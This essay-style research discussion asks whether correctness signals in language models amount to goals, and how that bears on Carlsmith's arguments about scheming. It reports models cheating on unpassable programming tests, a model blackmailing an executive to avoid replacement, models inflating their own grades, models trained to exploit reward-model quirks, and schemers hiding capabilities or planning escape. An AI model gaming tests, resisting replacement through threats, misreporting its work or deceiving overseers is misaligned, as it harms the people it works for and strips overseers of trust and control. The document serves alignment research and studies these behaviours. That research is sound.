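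Prompts that differ in a single number give a better sign of sensitivity to the world. In one example, a user reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, feels great and asks for more. At the higher dose, which is life-threatening, a direction for "terrified" is much more active just before the model replies. The higher dose means things may turn out worse for the user, but it doesn't necessarily change the model's chance of giving a good answer. Still, a model could represent the situation as terrifying because that helps it predict what a concerned assistant would write.

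### The "desperate" direction

The "desperate" direction is the hardest case for any division between monitoring and wanting, because it behaves like both. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a program could pass by checking a few of them and applying a formula, though it would give wrong sums for other lists. The researchers report that "desperate" was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the cheat had passed the tests.

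Steering showed that the "desperate" direction influences what the model does. The direction's course alone could not show this, because a monitor of success would follow much the same course with the sign reversed. Over seven such tasks, the model cheated in about 5% of runs when the researchers subtracted "desperate" at full strength, and in about 70% when they added it. "Calm" had the opposite effect, with cheating falling from about 65% when it was subtracted at full strength to about 10% when it was added. On the list task, the unsteered model cheated in 30% of runs. Adding a moderate amount of "desperate" raised this to 100%, and subtracting the same amount reduced it to zero.

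Someone who thinks correctness signals only track success can treat "desperate" as a forecast. On this account, steering makes the model represent honest methods as hopeless, which explains why it cheats when it does. It aims to pass the tests because the prompt told it to. On the view that monitoring already involves motivation, the same state registers the failure and drives the attempt to escape it.

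The two accounts make different predictions if the prompt changes what counts as success. Suppose the model were told that an honest report of failure would earn full marks. If the "desperate" direction represents a forecast of failure, adding it should produce more honest reports, because a model that expects its program to fail could earn full marks by saying so. If the direction represents an urge to make the tests pass, adding it should increase cheating as before. The experiment did not include this variant.

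The "desperate" direction also does not seem specific to the model's own performance. In another experiment, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and learned that the executive responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The direction became active when the model read the executive's plea to a colleague to keep the affair quiet, which was unrelated to how well the model was doing. It became active again as the model decided on blackmail. The model blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, 72% with a moderate amount of "desperate" added, and 0% with it subtracted. Adding either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend simply on how unpleasant the emotion is.

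The direction seems to represent the desperation of whichever character is relevant to the current text. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion directions mostly track the current or upcoming phrase, and found no activity that kept a lasting record of the assistant's emotional state. A model can access its earlier activity through its attention mechanism, so it may be able to rebuild the same state at each step. Even so, a state that appears when it fits the text is more like an actor's understanding of a part than a lasting want. It can still cause real blackmail, just as an actor absorbed in a fight scene can hurt someone.

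The model's behaviour in the programming tasks is better evidence of an aim than the direction is. The tasks blocked honest ways of passing, and in some runs the model tried one alternative after another until it found the formula, as the third test requires. The tasks also made passing different from writing a program that works, and in those runs the model chose to pass, so it was working towards the verdict. However, the prompt had asked for a program that passed, so the model may have followed its instructions too literally.

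### The useless key

An agent that follows instructions can look as if it wants things for their own sake. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, move through mazes drawn as text towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not affect how well the model did. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run.

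The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves took it towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

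This is in effect an unplanned version of the first test. Removing the door makes the key useless but leaves it about as easy to reach. Pick-ups fell from 100% to 17%, so the agent mostly treated the key as a means to an end. The remaining pick-ups look like a habit learned from text. Someone who saw only those runs might think the agent wants keys.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for the goal inside the model. A probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% of the maze's squares and placed the goal, on average, within two squares of its true position. The researchers used these decoded maps to test whether the agent's mistakes showed a lack of aim. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. In those cases the agent resembles Carla, who wanted to pass but had misremembered the lesson.

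An agent can accurately record where the goal square is without wanting to go there, so a plan to reach the square is better evidence of wanting. The best probe predicted the agent's next move 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. From activity before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. But the agent's choices did not change when the researchers patched single layers at the kind of tokens they had probed. They changed only when the researchers patched every layer at once, either at the text of the maze or just before the move. Probes can therefore read some of the plan, but nobody has shown that the signals they read guide the agent's choices.

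### A model with a known objective

Researchers need to try tests for wanting on a system whose aims they already know. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built something close to this by training a language model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that rate responses during training. The language model first learned from documents about supposed quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Further training then taught it to exploit some of these quirks, and it also exploited others that its training had never rewarded it for exploiting.

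The third test requires finding a new means to the same end, which separate habits would not easily explain. The model is also designed to prefer a good verdict to a good answer when the two conflict. This shows that training can produce behaviour that passes such tests, but not that ordinary training does. Smith and colleagues add that motives remain hard to tell from conditioned responses even in deliberately trained models. The model may have learned something as broad as "do what the documents say reward models like", which is as much a rule about text as an aim.

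The table shows how far each study goes towards meeting the four tests. A dash means that the study did not run the test.

| Study | Worth changes | Likelihood changes | One means blocked | Verdict against result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | In stated choices | In stated choices | – | – |
| Ajayi and colleagues | Partly, in stated choices | – | – | – |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Not met | – | – | – |
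| Nahum and colleagues | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Gilg and colleagues | Met for tasks | – | – | – |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Partly | – | Met in some runs | Verdict preferred in some runs |
| Arghal and colleagues | Mostly met, for the key | – | Met, with instructions | – |
| Marks and colleagues | – | – | Met | Verdict preferred, by design |

In all the clearest passes of these tests, a prompt or deliberate training had given the model its aim. Zhou and Ackerman made the cleanest attempt to find an aim that nobody had supplied, and they found none. This is weak evidence against such aims in the models they tested, which did not include the strongest available.

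A correctness probe could help researchers design a better experiment. In the example with A and B, they need to know that the model's own estimates are 0.6 and 0.9, and that these don't change when A becomes worth more. They could check both with a well-calibrated probe. If the estimates stayed the same and the model switched from B to A at the predicted point, without being instructed to prefer A, the correctness signal could not explain the switch, and researchers would have a reason to look elsewhere in the network for the cause.

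## What scheming arguments need from a goal

A model could pass all four tests and still not be a schemer. Many employees want a promotion, but few feign loyalty for years to take over the company. Scheming requires a particular kind of goal and enough understanding of the situation to hide it.

### What a schemer needs

Carlsmith assumes that the models he discusses make and carry out plans to reach objectives, using what they know about the world. His estimate of about a 25% chance of scheming applies only to models that are goal-directed in this sense and understand their situation. If a future model had a 40% chance of meeting both conditions, its chance of scheming would be 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%. Evidence about whether models have goals affects the 40%, not the 25%.

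Besides planning, a schemer needs three things:

1. It understands that it is a model in training and knows what the training rewards, which Carlsmith calls situational awareness.
2. It cares about what happens after the training episode, which is the stretch of time over which training pushes it to get results.
3. It seeks reward during the episode because it expects this to bring power later.

A signal of success is useful for planning, but having one is weak evidence that a system plans. AlexNet estimates how likely its labels are to be right, but it only classifies images. Such a signal is also poor evidence of situational awareness. A model may have an internal signal that it will probably get a birth year wrong without representing the fact that a company will adjust its weights if it does.

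Of the things scheming arguments need from a goal, concern with what happens after the episode is the one that correctness signals support least. The state value that Xu and colleagues measured is the expected result of the current response, so by definition it leaves out everything after the last token. A signal would be better evidence if it changed with consequences a month away while the chance of a right answer stayed the same. Carlsmith warns that an episode may be longer than it looks, because training can reward effects beyond the unit developers call an episode. Developers might also train a model on long tasks, such as making money for a company over a year, and Carlsmith thinks such a model is more likely to end up caring about what happens after the episode as well.

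A correctness signal also doesn't show why a model seeks success. Ana might want to pass her exam for its own sake or because passing would get her into a college far from home, and either way she would be 90% sure that the answer is B. Good behaviour helps a schemer only if its goals survive training and later gain real influence, and Carlsmith has doubts about both. Training might change those goals. Suppose a woman plans to stack bricks in a desert for a million years and give her wages to charity, while a machine keeps adjusting her brain to make her stack better. By the end, she might care mostly about bricks instead of charity.

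### Clean and messy goal-directedness

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, distinguishes two ways in which a network could have goals. A network with clean goal-directedness stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. Messy goal-directedness comes from a tangle of heuristics and impulses, in which it is hard to say where a goal ends and a skill or a belief begins. People seem to be somewhere in between. They can plan how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also take a cookie as they pass the jar without having decided to. Carlsmith thinks AI systems will quite likely be messy too.

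If a model's goals are clean, meaning separate from the engine that pursues them, its correctness signal is part of the engine. A schemer with a hidden goal of making paperclips has to track whether its answers are right, and so does a model whose only goal is to answer correctly. Suppose 95% of schemers have such a signal, and so do 95% of other goal-directed models. Then finding the signal in a goal-directed model that had a 25% chance of being a schemer should leave that chance at 25%.

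If a model's goals are messy, a correctness signal could be part of one. The model might recheck its work when the signal is low, continue when it is high and abandon a line of thought when it drops. None of these habits is itself a goal, but the model's goal of getting right answers might consist entirely of them and many others like them. This fits the view that monitoring already involves motivation, and it is the case in which we would learn the most about a model's goals from a correctness signal.

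However, messy goals make scheming harder. Carlsmith imagines two men applying for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to donate his wages to help them, while Fred loves the work. Even if they are equally strong and clever, Bob will probably do the job worse, because his compassion makes him gentler and distracts him. A schemer with messy goals might likewise do worse in training than a model with a real interest in the task, and training would then tend to select against it.

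A schemer must also be ready to drop its good behaviour, so that behaviour has to depend on a calculation about power, which a habit of rechecking whenever the signal is low doesn't require. Carlsmith has some intuition that scheming takes a cleaner kind of goal-directedness than ordinary helpfulness does, but he doesn't press the point, and he observes that people seek power despite being messy. If the intuition is right, a correctness signal is most likely to be part of a model's goals in the models least suited to scheming.

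Rejecting the goal slot would not answer every argument for scheming, because Carlsmith does not rely only on counting goals. He also gives two arguments about the path that training takes. In one, a model picks up an ambitious long-term goal that happens to go with good performance. Once the model understands its situation, that goal gives it a reason to perform well in training. In the other, a model comes to understand its situation while its goal still keeps it from getting full reward, and the easiest way for training to increase its reward is to turn it into a schemer. Although neither argument is simply a count of goals, Carlsmith thinks both are stronger because many different goals could motivate scheming.

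The argument about the easiest change works best if the model has a goal slot, because a small adjustment has to redirect the rest of the model. The argument about a long-term goal depends less on a goal slot, since ambition can be one of many tangled drives. Correctness signals could also play a role in this second argument. They accompany good performance almost by definition, so a model might come to pursue a high signal as a goal.

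### A signal as a guide and as a target

A planner that chose actions because they raised its own correctness signal would be pursuing that signal, not merely tracking success. Carlsmith gives a reason to think that such a goal could arise with few extra parameters. To pursue something it already represents, a model may need little more than a pointer to it. Fifty bits can pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, and at one parameter per bit they take up a negligible part of a trillion-parameter model. Pointing to a signal already in the network should take about as few parameters. But the same is true of honesty, gold coins and reward, so the small number of parameters needed is little reason to expect this goal rather than another.

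Pursuing a signal also differs from using it as a guide. Let s be the model's later estimate that its answer is right. A planner guided by its estimates picks the action a with the highest

P(right | a)

as it judges now. A planner that pursues the signal picks the action with the highest

E[s | a]

which is the average value it expects the later estimate to have. The two quantities are equal if the later estimate will respond properly to whatever the model learns. Suppose a check is equally likely to raise the model's confidence to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. The average is 0.7, which is what its confidence should be before the check. The two planners therefore behave alike until some action would raise the signal more than it raises the chance of success. The hospital planner, for example, is guided by its classifier but would not tamper with it.

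A model might pursue its own signal, a good grade, or success in the world. The table gives invented numbers for three options open to a model that is writing a program.

| Option | Expected signal afterwards | Chance of a good grade | Chance that the program works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread its own reasoning until no doubts remain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Look up the answers the tests expect | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
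| Try new cases and fix the errors | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Rereading raises the signal because the reasoning becomes more familiar, much as people tend to believe a sentence that is easy to read. A model that pursued its own signal would reread, one that pursued the grade would look up the answers, and one whose goal was a working program would test it on new cases. All three could contain the same correctness signal. Observing the signal while a model cheats successfully often won't distinguish these goals, because the grade and the signal may rise together, as with the "desperate" direction.

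### Training on the model's own signal

Researchers have made a model's own estimate of success the reward in training, which is where one would most expect a model to start pursuing it. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes a method called Intuitor, which rewards self-certainty. For each token, self-certainty is

c = −(1/V) Σ log(V × p(v))

where V is the number of possible tokens, p(v) is the probability the model gives to token v, and the sum runs over all of them. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% give 0, while 90% and 10% give about 0.51. The score is the same whichever token is right, so it resembles the consistency that Yax and colleagues measured more than it resembles correctness.

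Training a model directly to increase this score made it more accurate at first, but then it collapsed. Intuitor, which uses certainty only to compare answers with one another, stayed stable in the same experiment. However, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, found that Intuitor also fails with longer training. In two small models, certainty kept rising while accuracy on maths problems fell to zero.

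Lu and colleagues got better results from the same signal by using it more selectively. Their method compares several answers to a question across the full range of token certainty, from most to least certain, and rewards only answers that beat at least three quarters of the others. This raised a small Qwen model's average score on 12 sets of problems from 24.0% to 39.2%, compared with 36.1% for training with the correct answers. A model's certainty can therefore be a good guide to success, even though training that keeps increasing certainty can destroy the connection.

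In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) rewarded models for the grades they gave themselves. Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, the grades it gave itself rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while an outside measure of quality stayed near 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward was the outside measure. When the models graded themselves but the reward ignored those grades, they still overrated their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward.

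They also prove that inflating grades is the best policy for an agent that maximises such a reward. If full marks are worth 1, honest work earns at most r < 1, and the discount factor is γ, an agent that always gives itself full marks gets a total of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that does one round of honest work first gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by 1 − r. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the first agent gets 10 and the second gets at most 9.2.

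A model's grades for its own work can rise together with its actual success. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) reports that a Qwen model trained on its own grades for answers to health questions also improved in most respects when GPT-4.1 did the grading. Grade inflation in Africa and Ting's experiment was worst on summaries, which are harder to judge than arithmetic.

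These experiments show what training does when it targets a model's estimate of success, but not that the model plans to raise that estimate. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, but Carlsmith notes that this leaves open what objective, if any, the model acquires. The Llama model may only have learned to write a high number after every summary. Africa and Ting's proof doesn't settle this, because it assumes an agent that maximises reward. Better evidence would come from blocking the usual way of raising the grade, for instance by having a second program check the grade, and seeing whether the model found another way without further training.

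### From seeking reward to scheming

Carlsmith sorts goal-directed models by what they pursue and why. He compares some of them to engineers who make widgets, and the table extends that comparison to all four classes.

| Class | What the model pursues | A similar engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Training saint | What the training is meant to reward | Wants to make the widgets the company ordered |
| Misgeneralized non-training-gamer | Something else that usually earns reward | Prefers a slightly different widget that also gets good reviews |
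| Reward-on-the-episode seeker | Reward in the current episode, for its own sake | Simply likes good performance reviews |
| Schemer | Reward now, as a means to power later | Wants good reviews in order to end up running the company |

A model that pursues a good grade for its own sake is a reward-on-the-episode seeker. A model that pursues success in the world is a training saint if training was meant to reward that success. A model that pursues its own signal is harder to classify, because the answer depends on what determines the reward. If the signal determines the reward, as self-certainty does in Intuitor, the model is seeking part of the reward process and counts as a reward-seeker. If a separate grader determines the reward, the signal only correlates with reward. In the programming example, a model that kept rereading would get a good grade 60% of the time instead of the 90% it could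 have achieved, so training would tend to weaken its goal.

A reward-seeker may lie, or try to take control of its grader, if this would increase its reward before the episode ends. To be a schemer, it would also have to care about something after the episode and believe that good grades now would bring it power later. The difference between the two can be small. Carlsmith describes a model whose goal is that nobody ever edits the number recorded as its reward. Guarding that number could require controlling people and computers for as long as the record exists. A model with the goal of keeping its correctness signal high forever would have a similar reason to seek power. Whether a model would scheme therefore depends more on how far into the future its goal extends than on whether the goal is about a signal, a grade or the world.

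Researchers can use this difference to distinguish reward-seekers from schemers. They can truthfully tell a model that bad behaviour will earn a high grade in the current episode. Carlsmith expects a reward-seeker to behave badly for the grade, while a schemer might refuse because it has more to gain by waiting. A schemer might also hide what it can do. If researchers ask a model to hack a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen, anyone can see whether it succeeded, so a reward-seeker has a strong reason to try. A schemer may prefer that nobody learns it can break into computers.

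A correctness signal could help detect deliberate failure. If a model gave a wrong answer when its signal was much higher for another answer, it would resemble Ben, who failed on purpose. A low signal for the answer it gave would not be enough, because the signal could also be low when the model had no better answer. Even a clear case would not show why the model answered wrongly, since a prompt might have told it to play someone ignorant. And a schemer that did its best throughout training would not give wrong answers when its signal favored better ones.

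A model pursuing a task can also do serious harm without scheming. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The company found no concealment and no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

### Goals outside the signal

Even if every correctness signal in a model were purely a forecast, the model could still have goals. A student can forecast whether she will pass an exam and also want to pass. A scheming model would especially need accurate forecasts. Carlsmith points out that it would have to keep checking whether an escape would succeed, while people tried to fool it with false opportunities. If wishful thinking distorted its estimates, it would be easier to catch.

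A system's goal could lie somewhere other than its signals of correctness and confidence. In the simulated town of Smallville, a character's goal was a sentence about a party in the character's description. In Gemma, a direction that ranks tasks is a better candidate than a signal of success. A goal could also lie in how a system uses its forecasts. DQN, for example, follows a rule of taking the action with the highest estimate, and studying the estimates alone would not reveal that rule. If goal reductionists are right, it is a mistake to look for the goal in any one place.

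The more likely a search is to find a goal, the more a failed search counts against there being one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a long-term goal. If studying correctness signals would reveal such a goal in 5% of the models that have one, and would never give a false alarm, finding nothing should lower that estimate to about 49%. If the method would instead reveal the goal in 90% of those models, the estimate should fall to about 9%. Researchers can estimate these detection rates by testing a method on models they have deliberately given a goal, as Marks and colleagues did, although a goal that arose by accident might be harder to find.
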